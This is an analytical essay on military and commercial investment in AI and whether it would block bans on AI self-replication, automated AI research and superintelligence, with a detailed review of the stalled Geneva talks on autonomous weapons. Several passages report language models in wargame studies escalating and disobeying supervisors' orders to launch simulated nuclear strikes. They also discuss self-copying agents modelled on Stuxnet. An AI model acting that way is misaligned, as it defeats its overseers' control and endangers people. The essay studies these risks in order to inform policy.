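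The $54 billion is therefore a request rather than committed money, but it is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wants. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that without the extra money the department would buy less, move more slowly, and perhaps favour cheap autonomous weapons over more elaborate ones, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* reports. Officials willing to cut other weapons to protect autonomous ones are unlikely to accept a treaty banning them.

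### What the drone money would buy

Oliverio gives a breakdown of the $53.6 billion under five headings.

| Heading | Amount requested | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

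If Congress had approved all of this and a worldwide ban on autonomous self-replication had taken effect the next day, the Pentagon could still have bought the drones and the guns and jammers that bring down enemy drones. It could also still have supplied the front and kept the new staff.

The heading closest to AI software is collaborative autonomy, which lets several machines work together. If an enemy shot down one drone in a group, another might take over its target. The second drone would already have the necessary software, so the group wouldn't need to copy an AI system to a new computer. Drones that passed software updates to one another would come closer to the copying that IDAIS proposed to ban. But the proposed ban covers only copying without explicit human approval, and an army could approve the update before take-off.

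A ban on autonomous weapon systems would require militaries to give up far more, possibly including many of the drones under the largest heading and much of the software that coordinates them. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told DefenseScoop (2026) that American forces needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. The claim that militaries have already invested in these weapons is strong, even without the $53.6 billion.

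Self-replication and superintelligence don't appear under any heading in the breakdown, but the headings are broad enough to include a small research project on either without naming it. The 8% also understates software spending, because the drones under the first heading come with their own software.

Critics could make a stronger case from another request, the $29.5 billion that the Congressional Research Service lists for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". This is separate from the drone money and more than six times the sum for collaborative autonomy. The table gives only a total, with no breakdown of what the money would buy. If it would buy computing centres and general-purpose models, this request is more relevant to superintelligence than the whole drone budget. It also depended on reconciliation, and the committee bills in the table include nothing for it.

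The Pentagon's plan for spending the drone money would also have strengthened political support for drones. An official told Task & Purpose that the group could spread its spending over as many as five years. It would spend heavily at first and then cut back, while still ordering enough to keep factories open. This would have given workers and local politicians a reason to defend the programme after the heavy spending ended.

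The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest when funding is steady, and that progress in building such an industry will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". Shares in Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman fell after the midterm elections as hopes of a spending surge faded, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats*. Investors had been counting on the money, so a constituency can evidently form around spending before Congress approves it.

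### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target start date of 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* that a four-star officer would lead the command, which would have equipment-buying powers like those of a military service. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's creation. Hegseth also announced new career fields in each military department for specialists in autonomous systems.

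Careers and commands create reliance that is hard to see in a budget. A drone programme can end with its contract, but an officer who has spent ten years in autonomous warfare, and whose promotion depends on it, will argue for another contract. The Army began to reorganise within a day of the announcement. Its acting secretary ordered a new command for future and autonomous systems and asked for autonomous units across its formations, including armour, aviation and engineering, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

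The command is still a plan. National Law Review explains that the president can create one under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander and Congress would probably have to legislate for the special buying powers. Senators on the armed services committee have proposed a similar command with narrower powers. A Pentagon memo published on 3 December set milestones, including choosing a nominee to lead the command by early January, but support in Congress looked uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Meanwhile, UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was being merged into a task force under Special Operations Command. The Pentagon has kept the goal of mass-produced drones through three organisations in about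 three years, which suggests that it is more committed to the drones than to any one office.

In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of Project Agincourt wrote that tests and combat would decide which systems to expand and which to cut, and that "the goal is not a particular drone". An army that works this way could easily give up one model of drone, but would find it much harder to give up autonomy in general, because its units, training and purchasing would all be designed around it.

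The Pentagon last updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2023. In May 2026 Michael told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. A person may not have time to approve a shot that quickly, so the military has a strong reason to want the interceptors to be autonomous.

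Unauthorised copying would not help the same commanders, who need to know how many machines they have, where the machines are and who controls them.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers usually describe war as modernising from mechanised forces to "informationized" ones, which fight with computer networks and precision weapons. They expect the next step to be "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI shapes command, sensing and weapons.

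The Chinese military's interest in AI predates the present boom in chatbots. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for CNAS, traces some of this interest to 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the strategy board game Go. The match made Chinese strategists wonder whether a machine could help plan a battle. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the intelligentization of the armed forces. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

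Under the doctrine, commanders would use software that combines reports from many sensors, predicts what the enemy will do and suggests a response before the enemy can react, and large numbers of drones and robots would work together with less human direction. Maven and the Pentagon's collaborative-autonomy programme have similar purposes. Each side cites the other's progress as a reason to hurry.

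Some of the Chinese writers Kania studied go further and imagine a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. This part of the literature best supports the critics, because a general who expects to lose any war fought at human speed has no obvious point at which to stop wanting more capable AI. But these writers are imagining faster decisions in battle, which do not require AI beyond human control.

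Other Chinese specialists doubt that their forces are ready even for the modest version. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 59 articles from Chinese-language journals. Many of the experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and weak testing, and about whether officers could trust the systems. The articles are not military orders, and the experts may exaggerate weaknesses to win funding, but the articles suggest that the doctrine is still partly a plan for the future.

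*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two CSET colleagues, identified 343 contracts involving AI among some 66,000 of the People's Liberation Army's equipment contracts from 2020. Drones and other autonomous vehicles were the largest category. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and their institutes still led, but many private firms also won contracts.

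The army has also turned to commercial language models. In October 2025, Reuters reported seeing a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek. Norinco, the firm that once advertised the ZM-87 blinding laser, had by then shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model. Tenders and trade displays are evidence of demand, but they do not establish that soldiers can use the products in combat.

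Nobody outside the Chinese government can reliably total these purchases. China publishes its defence budget as a single figure, sometimes divided into personnel, training and equipment, with no separate sum for AI. Secret contracts don't appear in public databases, and many public notices omit the price. Civilian ministries and local governments also pay for research that the military can use. *Harnessed Lightning* estimated that the army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but it extrapolated from public contracts that are now six years old. That estimate of past purchases isn't comparable to the Pentagon's $54 billion, which is a budget request mostly for hardware and support.

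China's forces have fielded drones with some autonomy, its institutes are working on command software, and its leaders have made reliance on AI an official aim. It is harder to tell how much Chinese units already depend on AI, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. A ban on military AI, unlike a ban on AI self-replication, would contradict a doctrine that Xi has endorsed at two party congresses.

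### Demand for the best general models

Critics can accept all this about drones and still argue that the investment that matters is in the most capable general-purpose models. Militaries also want these models, from which self-replication or automated AI research may emerge.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under a January 2026 strategy, the department is to become an "AI-first" force, experiment rapidly with leading commercial models and expand its computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that arms contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon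 has used Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran.

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows that it badly wants these models but dislikes conditions on their use. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. Since the Pentagon was ready to cut off a leading supplier, it presumably thinks it can replace Claude with another model. It therefore depends less on Claude than on having some model of that quality.

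That dependence is on models that already exist. If governments stopped companies from training anything more capable than the best models of 2026, an intelligence officer who uses one of those models to summarise reports could keep using it. She would not get the better model she expected next year, which may be a real loss, but her current work does not depend on it.

American officials nonetheless put a high value on next year's model, because they see AI as a race. Michael told the senators that the United States led China by six to twelve months and had to stay ahead in chips, power, innovation and capital. He also accused Chinese firms of "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. He said the copies lack the original safeguards and could help someone make cyber, biological or chemical weapons.

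An American official who measures the country's lead over China in months will see a one-sided halt as surrender. A mutual halt would preserve that lead, so the United States would lose less from it, provided that it could detect cheating. China would have more reason to object, since the halt would keep it in second place. For superintelligence and automated AI research, then, the military obstacle to a ban is more the value that governments expect from further progress than any present reliance on these capabilities.

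Expected value can also fall. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which researchers had language models play the leaders of rival countries, with choices from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. These games are weak evidence of how a model would behave inside a real command system, and companies have since replaced most of the models involved. But they illustrate the risk of disobedience, which generals take seriously in any subordinate. Browne's case for a ban depends on governments taking that risk seriously in superintelligence.

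Cyber operations are the military use of AI that comes closest to self-replication. An AI agent that breaks into one computer, installs its tools there and moves on to the next has many of the skills it would need to copy itself. Governments have found self-spreading code useful before. Stuxnet, a computer worm that many experts attribute to the United States and Israel, copied itself from machine to machine until it reached the controllers of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and then damaged the centrifuges. It also spread to thousands of unrelated computers, which helped outsiders discover it in 2010.

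A cyber command might want an AI agent that can copy itself from computer to computer, as Stuxnet did, and choose its own route. Armed forces publish too little about such operations for anyone to rule out that one is being developed. But Stuxnet spread beyond its target, which gives even a cyber command a reason to want control over the copies. The command might accept a ban on copying without human approval, but it would want to know whether an officer's approval of a mission covers every copy the agent makes during it.

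## How talks on autonomous weapons went while the weapons were being built

Campaigners began calling for a ban on autonomous weapon systems in 2012, long before the Pentagon asked for tens of billions of dollars to buy them, but there is still no treaty. Governments have discussed the weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

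### From the first meetings to the 2026 deadline

A few weapons could already choose their own targets when the talks began. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the radar. Naval guns such as the American Phalanx can shoot at incoming missiles without a sailor's approval. So a ban in 2014 would have come before armies used AI to find and attack vehicles and soldiers, but after they had begun using weapons with some autonomy.

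The Convention's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By September 2018 a clear majority of the states taking part wanted to start negotiating a treaty the following year. Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018) says that the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia strongly opposed any work towards a treaty and wanted to explore the weapons' possible benefits. In 2019 the members settled for eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

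In March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that a drone had picked out and killed anyone by itself. That December the Convention's members again failed to open negotiations and agreed only to ten more days of discussion in 2022, "finances permitting". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for the failure.

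Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave both armies a reason to make drones more autonomous. A remotely piloted drone is useless if the enemy jams its radio signal, so engineers added software that can complete an attack after the link fails. Mother Jones reports that on many drones in the war, AI takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. A person may still have picked the target.

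In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. That November the Convention's members asked the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a UN document (2025). In the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but votes don't oblige anyone to negotiate, 166 countries backed a resolution on the weapons in December 2024 and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports. In October 2026 the Assembly called for negotiations by 163 votes to five, with the United States and Israel now among the opponents, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

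Observers disagree about whether armies already use fully autonomous weapons. The ICRC says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that they are "already a reality". Experts cited by the news agency dpa see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The disagreement may be partly about terms, since a Harpy fits the ICRC's description but is not what most people picture as a killer robot. It is also about facts, because public evidence often does not show what the operator did in a particular attack, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. In Sudan, for example, drones caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited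 by Mother Jones, but that figure includes drones with different degrees of autonomy.

Armies at war rely on drones that can finish an attack on their own. It is much less certain that any army relies on weapons that search for people and kill them without a human choosing the target.

### What states agreed on 21 November 2026

The Convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years, but did not commit to making it binding. The expert group will write the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’* reports that the conference's president said some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

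This is a small advance on 2023, since the experts now have to draft an instrument rather than just list its elements. It also means Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, although the Los Angeles Times describes the deadline as one for launching negotiations.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. Supporters of a treaty doubt that a machine can make the judgements the law requires, such as whether an attack would harm too many civilians, and they ask who would answer for its mistakes. They also argue for acting early, and in Human Rights Watch's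 *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official urges governments to do so "before these systems become entrenched in military practice".

Russia replied that existing humanitarian law governs the weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. Russia also held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers taking part, including the European Union and campaign groups. The United States proposed non-binding guidelines and wanted five years to draft them. Israel opposed binding rules too.

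Reports conflict on whether two American allies, France and Germany, wanted binding rules. The Guardian, as relayed in РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. NPR, as relayed by International Business Times UK, counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. According to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, France was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding provisions. That may be why reporters placed it on both sides.

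The Guardian also reports that Ukraine, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were ready to. China's position is unclear. It had abstained in the General Assembly a month earlier, and a French researcher quoted by The Straits Times describes its stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

### Whether investment caused the deadlock

The states that have opposed a treaty most consistently are also leading developers of the weapons, as one would expect if investment were the cause of their opposition. American opposition has also hardened as the Pentagon's plans have grown. The United States did not vote against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, but it did vote against the 2026 one. These votes are an imperfect measure, because the 2024 resolution arranged consultations while the 2026 one called for negotiations, and the United States had changed presidents in between.

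Some countries' positions fit this explanation less well. The United States and Russia already opposed a treaty in 2018, five years before the Pentagon launched Replicator and eight years before it asked for $54 billion. Australia opposed one too, though Human Rights Watch did not count it among the states most involved in developing the weapons. Ukraine was open to a protocol in 2026, even though it probably depends on partly autonomous drones as much as any country does. If reliance alone determined countries' positions, Ukraine should have been among the most vocal opponents. It may have expected Russia to block the protocol anyway, or its own drones to remain legal because a person picks the target.

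Under the consensus rule, a few governments could block a much larger group. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 70 of the Convention's members had said by September 2026 that they were ready to negotiate. A simple majority vote could therefore have started negotiations. During the final night, a diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was still actively opposing them. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested other countries were hiding behind Russia and said "nobody's innocent".

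But the members adopted the blinding-laser protocol under the same consensus rule in 1995, when no state cared enough about the weapon to block the protocol. The rule lets any objecting state block a treaty, but it doesn't explain why states object. Majority voting would have produced a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the objecting states could have refused to join it.

Disputed definitions were a more convincing explanation a year or two ago. In September 2025 the expert group was still arguing over whether a weapon had to "identify" its target, as well as select and engage it, to count as autonomous, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The group's working draft from that December, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, includes all three verbs. Adding "identify" could narrow the category considerably, since a government might claim that its weapon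 isn't autonomous if a person identified the target beforehand.

In September 2026, however, the group adopted by consensus a final report that describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is. This shared description evidently wasn't enough, because two months later the members still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the report, according to РБК-Україна, and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. They seem to have understood the requirement but not wanted it.

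The war in Ukraine explains much of why drones have developed so quickly, and perhaps Russia's behaviour in Geneva. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to keep observers from criticising its alleged use of autonomous weapons. The war can't explain why Russia and the United States opposed a treaty in 2018 and 2021, before the full-scale invasion, but it may have made them less willing to compromise by showing how useful drones are.

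**Opposition by the major powers** is the explanation that best fits the whole period, but the opposition itself needs explaining. In 2018 the opponents talked about advantages they hoped to gain, as Germany had hoped to gain one from gas in 1915. They had research programmes and some older weapons to protect, but no large force that depended on AI. The opposition was also not entirely fixed. India, South Korea and Australia had each resisted a treaty in earlier years, and none of them voted against the 2026 resolution, although supporting a resolution commits a state to much less than accepting a treaty does.

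Most likely, a few powerful states expected the weapons to be valuable, and the consensus rule let them block a treaty. Later spending and fighting then made it harder for them to change their minds. Critics can fairly say that a broad ban on autonomous weapons now comes late, but advocates proposed it early and it failed anyway. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that investment ended a real chance of a ban, or that acting early is enough.

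### A narrower ban, or a treaty without the major powers

Supporters could still negotiate outside the Convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021, and some observers and former military officials raised it again after the November conference. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty might discourage members from buying the weapons or helping allies to use them, but Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out. The states that most want binding rules have kept returning to the talks in Geneva, presumably because a treaty without those three would not cover much of what worries them.

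The other possibility is a narrower ban. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest. Armies could then keep systems that intercept missiles or attack enemy ships, as long as they followed the restrictions. If governments resist bans in proportion to what they would lose, they should agree to this more readily than to a ban on all autonomous weapons.

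So far it hasn't been, although the conference never took a separate decision on the ICRC's two categories. An even milder draft, which AFP saw on the last night, would have opened negotiations on a framework protocol that mainly wrote down how existing humanitarian law applies to the weapons, with further rules only "where appropriate". That draft failed too. References to predictability and reliability had already been cut from the September report after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Hardly any commander wants an unpredictable weapon, but one plausible reason for refusing the words is that a legal standard of predictability would invite other governments to ask how secret software works.

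A ban on targeting people would also limit armies more than it first appears to, because soldiers are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine. It would be hard to verify too, since a drone that can recognise a truck may need only different training images to recognise a soldier. The November talks suggest that narrowing a ban helps little when powerful states object to any new legal obligation, or when their armies value the prohibited use.

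### Capabilities that no army fields

The expert group also cut references to the design and development of weapons from its final report. A ban on self-replication or superintelligence would have to cover development, and governments that refused to accept this for weapons may well refuse it for AI in general. They may also hope for an advantage from superintelligence, as the opponents of a weapons treaty hoped for one from autonomy in 2018. Self-replication without human approval might be easier to ban, since no delegation in Geneva has argued for its benefits.

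A ban on dangerous AI capabilities may also need fewer governments to agree than a ban on autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Mother Jones, says individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even make some autonomous weapons. The chips needed to train leading AI models are mostly in a few countries, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover much of that training without the consent of 128 states. According to РБК-Україна, American officials said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons at the APEC summit, while their delegates in Geneva were declining to accept a treaty.

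## What commercial investment in AI pays for

Companies are spending far more on AI than militaries are. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest operators of data centres, expect to spend at least $720 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. That is about thirteen times what the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group. The totals don't show how much of this money depends on any one capability.

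### What the trillion-dollar figures measure

News reports about AI often mention trillions of dollars, but they mix money that companies have spent with plans, forecasts, contracts and share prices.

Past spending is the easiest to establish. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $515 billion of capital spending by the four companies in the first nine months of 2026, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. The Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, puts third-quarter spending at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and says most of it went on chips and server sites. The totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

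The full-year figure is planned spending. It rose from more than $640 billion in January to about $725 billion after the first-quarter results, and was $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its own plan by $5 billion that month because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

The largest cloud companies have not yet spent a trillion dollars in a year, but Bank of America thinks they could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and would then pay out about $163 billion more than they took in. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, plans to spend $278 billion that year.

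Contracts are firmer than forecasts, but adding them to the capital spending would count some money twice. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At least $110 billion of Anthropic's spending is due to Amazon by 2036, and Amazon will use such payments to recover the cost of data centres already counted in its own capital spending. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.

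A company's valuation is not money spent. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that investors put about $11 billion into OpenAI in November. They bought less than 1% of the company, and $1.25 trillion is what the whole company would be worth at the price they paid. Anthropic's value on the day it joined the stock market, 19 November, was $1.1 trillion, $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion, depending on whether one counts shares still due to employees and others, and whether one uses the offer price of $83 or the opening price of $111.50.

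Revenue is a better guide to how much customers rely on AI today. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About half of that came in the third quarter, a pace of about $68 billion a year. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, and its reported revenue is unaudited. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) puts its yearly rate near $70 billion. But *OpenAI seek to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion valuation* (The News International) reports that the company told investors it had reached $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year.

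Most of the $104 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the same nine months was an accounting charge, not research spending. The company had sold notes that investors could convert into shares, and it recorded the charge because the notes became more valuable as the company did. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million.

### What a data centre could do after a ban

The owner of a data centre can use its chips to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. If governments banned automated AI research, the owner could still rent the same chips to a hospital, a bank or a film studio.

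Much of the AI computing capacity already runs existing models for customers. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that Alphabet is building capacity for outside developers as well as for its own Gemini models, and that its cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion. Anthropic billed 83% of its 2025 revenue by usage, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), so its customers were paying mostly to run existing models.

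Cluster owners would still lose some money by switching to permitted work. Clusters built for training have very fast connections among thousands of chips, and answering a customer's question rarely requires them. If every company stopped training larger models at the same time, a lot of computing capacity would come onto the market and rental prices would fall.

The bigger problem is Anthropic's contracts, under which it owes $69.8 billion over the next twelve months. That is roughly what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace, and it also has salaries and other bills to pay. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the total commitments at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, which works out to more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold any shares to the public, so it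 could bear a bad year, but it signed the contracts expecting much higher revenue.

It might earn that revenue by selling today's models to more people. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Most of these companies could presumably use far more AI than they do now. It is unclear whether they would pay enough for models that had stopped improving. Lenders also have a stake in whether they would, since five big technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

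### What investors are paying for

A critic can accept all of this about buildings and chips and still argue that investors have paid for capabilities that don't exist yet. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, supports this argument. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company says there that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models.

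In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

The share price also implies that investors expect the business to grow a lot. At the offer price, and counting all the shares still to be issued, they paid about 22 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. They would hardly do so for a business that they expected to stay the same size. But the growth doesn't have to come from a dangerous capability. It could come from selling ordinary office software to companies that don't yet use it.

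AI companies need the best model partly to beat their competitors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a weak third quarter because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. A ban that stopped all companies at the same level would protect each of them from losing ground to a rival's better model. It would not protect the leaders' profits for long, though, because cheaper firms would catch up once the leading models stopped improving, and prices would fall.

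### An illustration of what a ban might cost

How much a ban would cost a company's owners depends on how much of the company's value comes from the banned capability. Nobody knows that share, so the percentages below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the cost changes with it.

Investors who value a firm at $1.4 trillion when its annual revenue is $70 billion are paying 20 times revenue. These figures are close to those reported for OpenAI around the start of October, before it settled for a lower price. The assumption here is that a permanent ban destroys all the value that depends on the capability and leaves current revenue untouched.

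| Share of value that depends on the banned capability | Value lost | Value left | Value left as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,400 billion | 20 |
| 10% | $140 billion | $1,260 billion | 18 |
| 25% | $350 billion | $1,050 billion | 15 |
| 50% | $700 billion | $700 billion | 10 |
| 80% | $1,120 billion | $280 billion | 4 |

With a 25% share, the firm would still be worth more than the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026. With a 50% share, it would be worth less, and everyone who had bought since March would have lost money.

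Stock markets have absorbed losses of this size that had nothing to do with a ban. Alphabet lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in late October after it reported high spending and slower growth in its search business. Shareholders had no one to lobby about that loss, but they could lobby against a treaty before governments signed it.

A capability can account for much of a company's price even if investors think the company will probably never build it. Suppose investors value a company at $1.4 trillion, give it a one-in-five chance of building superintelligence, and expect success to add $3.5 trillion to its value. That chance is worth $700 billion, half the company's price. A ban on superintelligence would cost the owners $700 billion on the day it took effect, but customers would keep every product they already used.

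A ban would deprive these investors of something they hope for, whereas an army that gives up its minefields loses protection it already has. The investors can still lobby heavily against a ban, but a government can impose one without interrupting anyone's work.

The multiple is also uncertain. When investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, they were paying 25 times revenue if its revenue was $50 billion, and about 18 times if it was $70 billion. Neither multiple shows which future product they had in mind. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which may provide better evidence. If they fell sharply on the day that a treaty against superintelligence became likely, the fall would give a rough idea of what investors thought superintelligence was worth to the company.

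### What companies want from each capability

**Self-replication without approval** has no evident market. Cloud companies have for years sold software that starts extra copies of itself when a website gets busy, but the customer approves the copying and pays for the servers.

Anthropic treats such behaviour as a danger to its business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of catastrophic or existential risks if people misuse, replicate or weaponise AI systems, or let them act with great autonomy. The first risk listed is that the company's models have acted in ways that "no user or third party directed". In the illustration, self-replication belongs in or near the 0% row. Companies might still object to a badly written ban, such as one requiring a person to approve each copy of an ordinary program.

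OpenAI aims to have an **automated AI researcher** by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic already relies on a partial version. Its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and Anthropic was trying to attract investors when it published these figures. Even so, its engineers would lose a tool they use every day if a ban covered AI-written code.

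AI companies would lose much less if a ban covered only research with little or no human direction. Anthropic told investors in a legal filing that it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely for the fully autonomous design of new frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch. It was also considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control of that work. Given the filing, Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that a ban on fully autonomous research would ruin it.

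In the same filing, the company warns that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply faster AI-driven progress, and admits that it has not always noticed such acceleration promptly. Companies are moving from assistance towards autonomy in small steps, and each step makes the previous one look normal. So a ban on automated AI research would threaten little current revenue, but it would stop companies from carrying out the plans they have described to investors.

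Several firms say they aim to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the company was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft described his own version in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that November.

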